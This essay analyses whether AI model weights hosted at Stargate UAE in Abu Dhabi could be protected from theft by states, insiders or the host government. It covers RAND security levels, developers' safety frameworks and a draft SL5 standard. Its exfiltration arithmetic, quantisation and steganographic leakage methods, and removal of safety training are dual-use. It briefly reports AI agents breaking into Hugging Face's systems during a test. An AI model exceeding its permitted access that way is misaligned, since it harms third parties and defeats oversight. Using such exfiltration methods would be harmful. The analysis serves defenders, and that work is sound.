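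Defenders could reasonably reply that a developer doesn't need a federal rule to make it guard its most valuable asset, since OpenAI would bear the commercial loss if someone stole its model and so has a strong reason to pay for protection. But OpenAI would not bear all of the damage if a hostile state used the stolen model to attack American networks, and a company that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than the country would want. BIS had based its 2025 rule on the national-security part of that damage, but after July the government left the matter to the developers.

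### Becoming a US company by 6 April 2027

If G42 and Core42 fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to BIS to keep their approved status under the exemption. BIS stated this condition in the explanation accompanying the rule, but the regulation itself provides only that the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives further notice. Even if G42 became a US company, it would therefore still need BIS to act, most likely by moving it to the list of US companies.

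If G42 applies, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. A refusal would harm G42 less than it would have in July, because G42 would be treated like other Emirati companies, which need licences but have a presumption of approval. Licences can carry conditions, so G42 might again face binding security terms if it stayed Emirati, but it would have none if it became American. The expiry could therefore be the best part of the rule for anyone concerned mainly with the security of weights.

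Nobody seems to know what becoming a US company involves. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language. G42 might have to register in an American state, sell a majority to American investors, or put sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. The Wall Street Journal's sources say Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to be mostly American-owned, and Bloomberg reported talks about a majority sale in September. G42 has declined to discuss the matter beyond pointing to its existing American shareholders and offices. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

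Registering the company in Delaware would change nothing at the data centre. Sheikh Tahnoun could still control the company, and the same people would decide who enters the building.

A majority sale to American owners would matter more. Today the national security adviser controls G42, so an order from the adviser is an order from the company's owner. After a sale, G42's managers would answer to a board with strong reasons to refuse such an order and report it to Washington. Someone could still bribe or threaten an individual employee, but getting into the building quietly with the company's approval would become much harder. US courts could also demand G42's records after a theft. If the state seized the site, it would be taking American property, which should make retaliation more likely.

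Even so, the host state would keep its police, its visa powers and its control of the electricity supply. Changing the landlord's owner changes who must cooperate with a secret entry, but it does little to stop the state from entering on its own authority.

G42's own sales pitch supports this view. The company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing that stays under their political and legal control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would fatally compromise the offer, because American law lets investigators with a warrant reach a US company's data anywhere in the world. Customers buy sovereign AI because they believe that whoever has legal power over a data centre can get at what is inside, and critics who worry about weights in Abu Dhabi believe the same. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy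 Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM in a discussion of data that states store abroad that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs in it.

### The whole package on RAND's scale

Neither G42 nor any of these officials uses RAND's levels, so the entries below are again estimates.

| What defenders rely on | Strongest attacker class it would probably stop | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
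| US export permissions for exempt buyers | None | They contain no security terms for a site |
| G42's environment, as described | OC2, and many OC3 operations | Good access control and screening, but no rules specific to weights |
| G42's environment with American staff running the servers | OC3 | Local employees lose their software access to the weights |

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, provides the best independent evidence. It describes a CSIS team's visit to a G42 data centre before the partners announced Stargate UAE. Representatives of G42 and Microsoft told the visitors that the data centre's security matched typical US commercial standards, and the visitors found nothing to contradict that. They then asked whether commercial controls, in either country, would be enough to protect against states.

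On RAND's scale, competent commercial practice is roughly SL2, while staff screening, segregation and close monitoring belong to SL3, so G42's environment as described falls between the two. Where OpenAI or Oracle alone controls the servers, SL3 is a fair estimate. That is close to the minimum that Egan and the Carnegie researchers asked for, so defenders and critics disagree less about technical standards than about who can enforce them.

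The estimate could easily be a level too low, because Microsoft operates some of the best-defended clouds in the world and may have privately asked G42 for much stronger controls than G42 advertises. It could also be too high if the controls exist mainly as policy documents. No level is worth assigning to the package's security against the host state, because Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42.

Some missing documents would narrow the range. An outside assessment against the FedRAMP High baseline would greatly strengthen the case for SL3. The conditions on the November 2025 licences would show whether Commerce imposed any requirements on weights, and the assurance agreement might contain the rule on physical separation that Smith was considering in 2024. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* advises G42's customers to ask for administrator lists, service logs, records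 of who was present when staff created the encryption keys, and the location of backups. A developer with a model hosted there would want the same information. The records of key creation matter most, because they would show who had a chance to copy the keys.

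## What AI developers promise for their own weights

Since BIS deleted its export category for model weights in November 2026, the protection of weights stored in Abu Dhabi has depended mainly on the developer's own commitments. Most large developers publish a safety framework, which lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protection the company would then apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks, including one from G42, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

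### Google DeepMind: RAND's numbers, with exits

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets thresholds at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm and recommends a RAND security level for each. Google adopts only RAND's goals, meaning the attackers a site should stop, and leaves out RAND's lists of concrete measures. A Google model could therefore be "at SL3" without meeting the federal contractor rules that RAND lists for that level.

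Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for its three misuse thresholds, which cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. SL2+ is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups, such as background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk and round-the-clock incident response. Earlier versions of the framework recommended plain SL2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance. SL2+ probably falls between SL2 and SL3, because it targets nearly the same attackers as SL3, those RAND puts in OC3, but includes an unspecified share of SL3's measures.

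Google recommends SL3 once people have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially. It recommends SL4 for a model that could, at about the same cost, fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Google does not recommend SL5 at any threshold.

Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still sets only SL2+ for such a model, because it expects defenders to use AI to protect themselves after a theft and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. Some recent evidence supports its expectation about defenders. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's specialised hacking model helped find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave the model to a small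 group of vetted customers, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes. But someone who stole such a model before the repairs were finished could look for the same flaws, and many machines go months without an update. Google's argument works only if defenders repair the flaws before a model is stolen, and Google doesn't estimate how long either would take.

For biological and chemical weapons, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is probably true, but a capable thief could steal the weights and leak or sell them to those people.

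The recommended levels are also not binding. Google can accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The GovAI post objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

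### OpenAI: a Critical model without a published weight standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs security controls that include strictly limited access, encryption, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI aligns its practices with standards such as NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, but does not specify a baseline in either.

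OpenAI's list of controls does not include a RAND level or identify any attacker as out of scope. A site with these controls would probably fall between SL2 and SL3. Joint approval and tight access belong at SL3, but the list lacks SL3's requirement that staff access the weights only through a narrow interface.

OpenAI's 2025 framework set no security standard for Critical models, but the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified one. That promise began to apply in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for its unreleased model Astra.

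OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced stronger weight protection and encryption, isolated test environments and restricted network access. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it slowed down so that its security, monitoring and alignment standards could stay ahead of the risks. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model.

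OpenAI has described real measures but has not published a standard for Critical weight security. It did not give a RAND level in any of the three announcements or say which kind of thief Astra's weights should withstand. An outsider can't place the model on the scale from a list like this, because sites at SL3 and SL4 could both claim "enhanced" encryption and isolation. OpenAI may have a much more exact standard that it keeps private to avoid helping attackers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework in August, and no new version appears to have followed by November.

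When OpenAI explained what a Critical cyber model requires, it named two dangers: malicious users and unauthorised harmful actions by the model. It did not name theft, although a thief would become a malicious user whom OpenAI could not monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into cyber misuse, against 59% for the previous model. Those refusals come from training, which someone who holds the weights could undo with further training. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Astra would be harder and more expensive to retrain, but a state could easily afford it.

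Under Google's thresholds, a model with Astra's hacking skill would need SL2+, or SL3 if its developer had also used it to speed up AI research substantially. Neither company has publicly committed to securing a model at SL4 on the basis of its cyber capabilities.

### Anthropic: the attackers it left out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, was unusually explicit about which thieves Anthropic did not expect to stop. The company used its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and a model needed the third, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. A model that could automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher also needed ASL-3 security.

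Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, reasoning that the model would add little to what they could already do. It also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Among employees, it promised to guard only against those without access to the systems that processed the weights.

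This is roughly SL3 against outsiders but lower against insiders, because RAND's OC3 includes disgruntled employees who already have access. Anthropic has since replaced this version of its policy with one that includes published Risk Reports, so the exclusions are evidence of what it accepted in 2025 and may not reflect its current position.

| Developer and date | What triggers the requirement | Weight security | RAND level |
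|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe risk from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Between SL2 and SL3 (estimate) |
| | Substantial acceleration of AI progress | SL3 | Named by Google |
| | Full automation of its AI research teams | SL4, which Google says the whole field must adopt | Named by Google |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High in any of the three areas | A published list of controls | Between SL2 and SL3 (estimate) |
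| | Critical in any of the three areas | No standard; development halts until one exists | None |
| Anthropic, May 2025, since replaced | Help with weapons of mass destruction, or automation of an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 | About SL3, lower for insiders (estimate) |

### Do the promises follow the weights abroad?

Google and OpenAI tie their requirements to what a model can do, and neither varies them by location. On a generous reading, a copy in Abu Dhabi gets the same protection as a copy in Texas. But the controls mostly cover things a developer manages itself, such as accounts, software and its own staff. OpenAI requires physical and data centre security as one layer of defence, but does not explain how to provide it where another company owns the building and the state controls the police.

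OpenAI published its framework a month before the partners announced Stargate UAE. The framework's closest provision for a partner like G42 is a clause on vetting suppliers, which appears under software supply chains and would cover a hosting partner only on a loose reading. In August 2026 OpenAI also promised to give outside organisations that test its models "recommended security controls" for risky work. A recommendation to a testing partner is weaker than a condition on a hosting partner, and OpenAI announced no such condition for Astra.

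Its three Astra announcements also set no limits on the countries where it may store or run the model, and none mentioned Stargate UAE. The limits it did announce apply to users. Only vetted customers get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, through an access programme called Daybreak. That does little to reduce the loss from a theft, because servers for ordinary customers probably use tighter filters but hold the same weights as servers for vetted ones.

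The strongest isolation OpenAI has described would not apply to a site in Abu Dhabi that serves customers either. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and cuts the entire training cluster off from the internet. This is meant to contain the model, but it would also obstruct a remote thief. A site that answers customers can't be cut off in this way, and OpenAI says that after release it relies more on the model's good behaviour and on system-level controls.

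OpenAI could close much of this gap with a one-sentence public commitment to apply its strictest weight controls at every site that holds Astra, whoever owns the building. It may already have made this commitment in private contracts. G42's own framework is no substitute, because a policy of this kind governs the models a company develops or releases itself, not a tenant's weights.

### How well developers protect weights now

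No developer publishes its RAND level, so the available figures are informed guesses by people close to the work.

In February 2024, Ladish put most labs between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and had talked at length with RAND's researchers, but he was judging from outside. He thought commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but not SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

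Thiergart (2025) gave a slightly higher estimate on 30 May 2025 in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly to SL3, while a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4 and others were still at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which has about 40 members from across the industry, so she hears from the labs' security staff, but she stressed that the estimate was her own. She also said some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, a practice that RAND expects a company to have stopped by SL2.

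More recent evidence is indirect, because it concerns priorities rather than any lab's actual defences. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Using confidential computing to protect weights and other key components ranked fourth in importance, and developing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. RAND lists confidential computing under SL4, so if experts still rank it among the main tasks ahead, few labs have probably completed that level. Several of the survey's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs.

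The Hugging Face incident also bears on the estimate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Controlling what leaves a system is one of the aims of SL4, and the test environment evidently failed to do it. But companies don't serve customers from test environments, and OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the attack. It has since rebuilt its research systems.

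SL3 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the leading American developers in late 2026, with an error of up to one level either way. The two direct estimates are old, and security teams have had time to improve their defences since, but attackers have improved too. RAND's 2024 scores assumed that crime syndicates rarely had a stock of zero-days. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. If criminals get tools that good, a site that stopped OC3 attackers in 2024 will no longer do so with the same defences, and its security level will have fallen.

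### Is a higher demand in the Gulf a double standard?

Defenders of the Gulf deals can object that requiring SL4 or SL5 in Abu Dhabi looks like a penalty for being foreign if American companies keep the same model at around SL3 in Texas. This objection does not apply to most of the critics, since the Carnegie researchers' and Egan's terms amount to about SL3. Aschenbrenner wanted protection against states, but he wanted it for American clusters as well.

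The reply is largely right about Chinese intelligence. Suppose, in the earlier formula for two sites, that China has a 40% chance a year of stealing the model in Texas (*h*) and the same chance in the Gulf (*g*), for a total risk of 64%. If the Gulf site moves up a level and its risk falls to 10%, the total is still 46%, because China could still steal the model in Texas. Cutting the risk to 10% at both sites brings the total down to 19%. Demanding more of the Gulf alone therefore achieves little. Keeping the weights out of the Gulf would leave the total at 40%, lower than the 46% from hosting them there at the higher level. A critic worried only about China should ask for better security everywhere, or for no Gulf copy until American sites improve.

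Google similarly says its recommended levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them, since a thief who can't get one company's model may get another's. An Emirati official could fairly apply the same logic to two copies of one model.

The same security checklist stops fewer attackers in Abu Dhabi than in Texas because in Abu Dhabi the host state licenses the guards and commands the police. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not promise to stop Chinese spies who targeted the company in the United States, or a host state that wanted the weights, but the host state would start with far better access than the spies. Because the same promise covers less in the Gulf, asking for extra protection there holds both places to the same standard of risk.

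The host's access justifies specific extra measures, and a higher RAND security level would provide only some of them. Encryption keys held remotely, locked cages staffed by the developer's own employees, and a rehearsed plan to erase the weights would protect the weights from the host better than completing the SL4 list, and a developer could add them to an SL3 site. SL5 would be a strange condition for approving a Gulf site now, because no developer has reached it at home.

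Another reason to treat the copies differently is that only the main site is unavoidable, since a developer has to keep its weights somewhere. A copy in Abu Dhabi is optional, so the developer should expect to show that faster service or access to a market is worth the added risk. But the same test applies to a second site in Ohio or a third in Frankfurt. A critic who accepts those sites but rejects Abu Dhabi has to justify the difference by pointing to the host.

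## Whether a Gulf site could meet the 2026 standard for the highest level

A 2025 study, reported in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that neither existing data centres nor the AI labs could keep weights from state-level thieves. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a draft SL5 standard on behalf of the SL5 Task Force. They designed it against OC5, RAND's strongest attacker class, and included only the measures that a company must start years in advance.

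The standard describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks within it that hold the machines for training, running and studying the model. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave, as RAND already asks at SL4. To copy a model between enclaves, someone has to carry it on encrypted storage media.

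The machines are in rooms built to part of the US rules for SCIFs. These rooms have interlocking double doors, contain no wireless devices, and almost never have windows. They also have shielding, because a skilled listener can learn what a computer is doing from its radio emissions. The racks that hold the model need further shielding that weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power. Only staff at the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and even they must have a second authorised person present.

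Thiergart and colleagues give no number for the data limit, and they doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The company's own security chief would certify the building, and they ask whether this certification is worth much compared with government accreditation. The developer also decides which models the standard covers, so OpenAI could adopt the whole standard in the United States and still send Abu Dhabi a model it had not included.

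### A closed network has no customers

Stargate UAE is meant to answer requests from outside, but the first rule of the 2026 draft standard prohibits external connections. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a lab whose models do AI research internally, because they expect such work to become worth more than selling answers. A site that sold answers to Emirati ministries would break the rule whether it was in Abu Dhabi or Texas.

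RAND's August 2026 design for inference-only SL5 sites covers the case the draft leaves out. It divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins them with data diodes, and uses formal methods to prove mathematically that a component does only what its specification allows.

A data diode can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so that data can travel only one way. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that a firewall is no substitute because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can rewrite its rules, whereas no software flaw can add a missing transmitter to a diode. The theory behind the device, which the paper also sets out, is that if no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker has taken complete control of it.

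An inference site can't have that guarantee, because its answers have to leave. It needs at least one inward link for questions and one outward link for answers, which together allow two-way communication. The diodes still help, since each link can be narrow and engineers can check each one separately. But how well the weights are protected then depends on how much data the outward link carries and what the machines send over it.

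RAND thinks companies could build such centres today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The two judgments probably differ because the new sites would do so little. RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor match for a commercial service that changes its models and software every few months. The centres are still only a plan, and RAND urges others to begin detailed design and prototypes.

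### How much a busy site sends out

Earlier sections used a hypothetical two-terabyte model, which would take about 23 days to leak through a link limited to one megabyte per second. Suppose a site running this model sends its customers 10 billion tokens a day. At four bytes each, that is 40 gigabytes, so the weights are the size of 50 days of ordinary output. The last column below assumes a thief who controls the servers and hides stolen data in 1% of what the site normally sends.

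| Tokens sent per day | Data sent per day | Ordinary output that equals the weights | Time to leak the weights in 1% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 500 days | 137 years |
| 10 billion | 40 GB | 50 days | Almost 14 years |
| 100 billion | 400 GB | 5 days | 500 days |
| 1 trillion | 4 TB | Half a day | 50 days |

A data limit works well for the first two rows and badly for the last. A trillion tokens a day would give 2,500 tokens each to 400 million people, a tenth of the audience the UAE's ambassador claimed for the campus. Thiergart and colleagues say that their limit assumes the weights are much larger than the output, and that a developer needs other controls where they are not. The busiest inference sites do not meet this assumption.

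Even at the quieter site, the limit has to allow for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity that a thief could use. If peak traffic is twice the average, a site sending 10 billion tokens a day needs about 0.93 megabytes per second at its peak, so a limit of one megabyte per second is just enough. Over a whole day, that link could carry 86 gigabytes, but customers use 40. A thief who filled the idle capacity would have the weights in about 43 days without delaying any answers. Someone therefore has to compare the bytes that leave with the answers that customers requested, and the draft asks for this kind of accounting.

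The thief can also shrink the file. If the two terabytes store each weight in 16 bits, rounding every weight to four bits leaves 500 gigabytes and cuts the 23 days to about six, though it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

The developer can also shrink the output. Some models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and the draft suggests removing it before anything leaves the enclave. The site could also send each token as a number instead of as text. With a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, each number takes 18 bits, or 2.25 bytes, which cuts the traffic by 44%. Splitting the service into ten enclaves, each with a tenth of the limit, would slow a thief who had broken into only one, but not a thief who had compromised the software that all ten share, since each enclave could leak a different tenth of the file.

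Another defence is to check the model's answers for hidden data. A compromised server can hide data in its choice between equally plausible words, and a verifier can test whether the model would have chosen those words. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that such a test quickly caught the cruder attacks on all four models it covered. Some attackers who knew the random seed behind the model's word choices escaped detection over 250 responses by leaking only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, our quieter site would need about 146 years to leak two terabytes, so the test makes theft of the whole file impractical there.

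A limit on outgoing data doesn't protect small secrets such as encryption keys. A 256-bit key would leak at the same rate in about 8,500 tokens, which is a few long answers. This matters most where a thief can also get into the building. Someone who took the storage drives from a rack would have two terabytes of encrypted weights, and the limit would not slow that theft. A compromised server could then send out the key in what looked like ordinary customer traffic.

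### Sorting the controls for Abu Dhabi

The table sorts the draft's main controls by what each would need from the UAE. The grouping is an estimate and concerns whether each control would work, regardless of the developer's other sites.

| Control | Would it hold in Abu Dhabi? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only signed code runs near the weights | Works anywhere | The developer signs the code at home |
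| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Works anywhere | It slows every thief who uses the cable, the host included |
| Two people approve each operation on the weights | Works anywhere | One of the two can be in the United States |
| Two encryptors from different makers on links between sites | Works anywhere | Local carriers see only scrambled traffic |
| SCIF-style construction | Needs the host's consent | The host decides who may build and inspect |
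| Deep vetting of staff | Needs the host's consent | Some of the files and all of the visas are Emirati |
| Guards who answer to the developer | Needs the host's consent | The state licenses private guards |
| Armoured, alarmed conduit for cables between buildings | Needs the host's consent | The conduit crosses the host's land |
| Two authorised people present in the server room | Fails if the host attacks | Police can detain both |
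| Alarm response within five minutes | Fails if the host attacks | The responders may be the intruders' colleagues |
| Tamper protection on today's chips | Fails if the host attacks | Makers don't promise it against physical attack |
| Keeping the service running | Fails if the host attacks | The state supplies the electricity |

Controls that work anywhere are mostly software, cryptography and small pieces of hardware that the developer can prepare in the United States. Critics of the Gulf usually underrate them. A Chinese team trying to break in over the network would face nearly the same obstacles in Abu Dhabi as in Virginia, and the kind of site RAND describes could in principle reach SL5 against that team if the UAE agreed to everything in the middle of the table. It is harder to say whether the UAE would agree and whether anyone could check.

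### Building on another government's land

The United States has long built rooms abroad for handling secret intelligence. The rules for building them are in *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs v15*, a manual from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies. The manual sorts foreign buildings into three categories, based on the State Department's ratings of how likely technical spying is in each place. The State Department does not publish those ratings, so an outsider can't tell which category applies to Abu Dhabi, but several rules apply in all three.

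American firms and citizens must do the general construction. Americans with security clearances must do the finishing work, such as closing up the walls, because that is the last chance to hide something inside them. Specially trained technicians watch any uncleared workers, and cleared American guards control the gates. Local guards may search people and bags only under American supervision. The American site security manager must have unrestricted access at all hours, or an agreed alternative.

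Stargate UAE's first buildings would fail under those rules because Dubai's state investment company owns the contractor. ODNI does let officials approve foreign builders on military sites if they add other safeguards. Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, is close to the campus, but it is a poor place to move to because it is a wartime target.

ODNI's manual also has a storage rule that is awkward for a data centre. It discourages "open storage" abroad, which means leaving secret material outside safes. Where officials allow it, cleared Americans must staff the building around the clock. Weights in use stay decrypted in memory day and night, so the nearest equivalent is open storage. Keeping two people in one room for all 168 hours of a week takes about ten staff, allowing for holidays. They would live in Abu Dhabi on Emirati visas, which conflicts with the advice to keep few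 people there whom the host could pressure. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving them keys to the room but no accounts on the machines.

Vetting is similarly circular. For non-American workers, ODNI requires checks of criminal and security files, including those of host-country agencies, as far as local law allows. If Emirati intelligence has recruited a technician, Emirati files will not reveal it. Thiergart and colleagues list vetting non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices among their unsolved problems.

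The United States conceded these points when it built its new embassy in Moscow. Under a 1972 agreement, each superpower would build its new embassy according to the host's building practices. Soviet factories cast concrete sections off site without American supervision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that 20 to 30 US Navy builders watched more than 800 Soviet workers. At their own new embassy in Washington, the Soviets had about 30 people watching 100 Americans.

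The Soviets were also stricter about materials. They refused concrete made off site and X-rayed all the steel the night before it went up, according to an account by John Carl Warnecke Sr. in the Los Angeles Times (1987). They had found listening devices in the walls of their own housing complex in Washington, so democracies bugged foreign governments' buildings too.

The United States stopped work on its new Moscow embassy in August 1985, with the building 65% complete. Workers had buried microphones in the concrete along with altered steel rods, and had added spare diodes, wrenches and pipes to confuse metal detectors. *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy* (Los Angeles Times) reports that X-rays missed the devices and that inspectors found them only with a new kind of detector. This is a reason for caution about the SL5 draft, which counts X-ray examination among its ways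 of finding tampered hardware. The comparison is limited, because inspectors can also take a server apart, which they can't do with a building's foundation.

Several studies concluded that the half-built US embassy in Moscow could never be safe, and the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices* reports the president's decision to demolish it. The government eventually chose the cheaper option of replacing the top floors. Contractors with top-secret clearances built the new floors with materials that armed American guards escorted from Finland, and ordinary public business went on the lower floors. The embassy opened in 2000 and had cost more than $370 million.

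A developer could copy that solution in Abu Dhabi. A frontier model needs only a small part of a one-gigawatt campus, so a cleared American crew could build one hall inside the existing shell, and the other halls could run less sensitive work. The cost would be minor, since even the whole Moscow embassy, adjusted for inflation, would come to a few per cent of Stargate UAE's reported $30 billion. Time is a bigger obstacle. The new floors in Moscow took from September 1997 to May 2000, and developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time. To avoid this problem, the State Department's manual (2002) forbids covered projects abroad to begin until officials have approved their security.

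The rebuilding in Moscow also needed the host's permission, which Russia gave in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Six months earlier, the head of the KGB had given the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugs and a case of the instruments. Strauss told him that people would assume he had handed over three-quarters of them and kept the rest. An Emirati assurance about Stargate UAE's walls would raise the same doubt, even if honest, and only American control of construction from the start would have removed it.

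A host can agree to a great deal when it has its own reasons to, as Australia did at Pine Gap. On a smaller scale, EnterpriseAM reports that Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre since 2019, and that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. That is close to what a developer would want from the UAE, but Luxembourg agreed to this for another government rather than a company, and nobody supposes that it wants Estonia's data.

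### When the host is the attacker

Even if the UAE agreed to American builders, American guards and a treaty like Estonia's, it could later change its mind and send soldiers to the site. The walls would delay them for minutes, and the alarm would ring in a control room that calls the local police. Only the security built into the chip would then protect the weights.

The SL5 draft requires chips that protect their compute cores and memory against someone with tools and time. Such chips are not on the market. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on the server's main processor for part of its isolation. Academic teams defeated the protection on these processors in 2025.

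Gekker and colleagues include a tamper-proof "secure weight module" among their priorities. It would do all the computing on the weights inside a sealed boundary, run no general-purpose software, and accept only a few fixed kinds of request. If it worked as intended, a host with soldiers in the building could query the model or break the module, but could not read the weights. Tamper protection would then move to the top of the table, among the controls that work anywhere, and much of the case against Gulf hosting would weaken.

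A Gulf site is some years away from meeting the standard. Chip designers have to include these features before they finalize a design for manufacture, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that suitable chips will arrive in time for their own target of 2028 or 2029. The module would also have to withstand a longer attack in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. A burglar in Texas would have one night with it, while a host government could keep it for a year, give it to a laboratory, and try again with another if the first erased itself.

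No arrangement available in 2026 would bring a Gulf site to SL5 against the host. A developer can make a seizure slow and easy to detect, and it can keep its newest model elsewhere so that the host would gain less.

### Missiles, dispersal and the one-facility rule

The Task Force's definition of SL5 also covers keeping the system available, which has become a practical concern since the war with Iran began in February 2026. In March, Iran damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to EnterpriseAM, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit the Bahrain site for its role in providing intelligence to the US military. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones.

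Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE specifically in April, when they released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Reuters later confirmed the location, which had not been public, with two people familiar with the matter. A data hall built by security-cleared Americans, guarded by Americans and hosting a model that helps the US government would look even more like a military target. Some measures that raise a site's security level might therefore make a missile strike more likely.

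In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan to build the campus on a single site of ten square miles, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead. Officials were considering underground construction, interceptors against drones and missiles, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final.

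Dispersal makes sense against missiles but conflicts with the SL5 draft, which doesn't allow an enclave to span several sites. Thiergart and colleagues let a developer run several enclaves in different places but forbid direct network connections between them, so each site would need its own complete copy of the weights, vetted staff and secure rooms. The draft acknowledges that training one model across the sites might be impossible. Running a finished model is easier, since it fits in one building.

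Each added copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. If five sites each had an independent 10% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Shared software and staff would lower this figure, but it would still exceed 10%. New versions of the weights would also have to reach the Gulf from an enclave in the United States. A cable too slow for thieves to steal the weights over would also be too slow for sending them, so couriers would have to carry every new version on encrypted drives. Six releases a year to five sites would mean 30 trips a year through Emirati airports and on Emirati roads.

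A developer could avoid most of this by keeping its weights at one Gulf site and using a data centre in Europe as the backup. If a missile hit the Gulf site, users would wait slightly longer for answers, but the developer would still have other copies of the model. Customers whose data must stay in the UAE would object and want a second Emirati site. Adding one would give them better service in wartime but increase the risk of theft.

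Putting the enclave underground would help in some ways, because rock blocks radio emissions and a tunnel has few entrances to watch. But the host's contractors would presumably dig the tunnel, and if the mountain also held the Emirati military's data, Emirati soldiers would be at the entrance. The US rules on construction abroad are meant to prevent roughly that situation.

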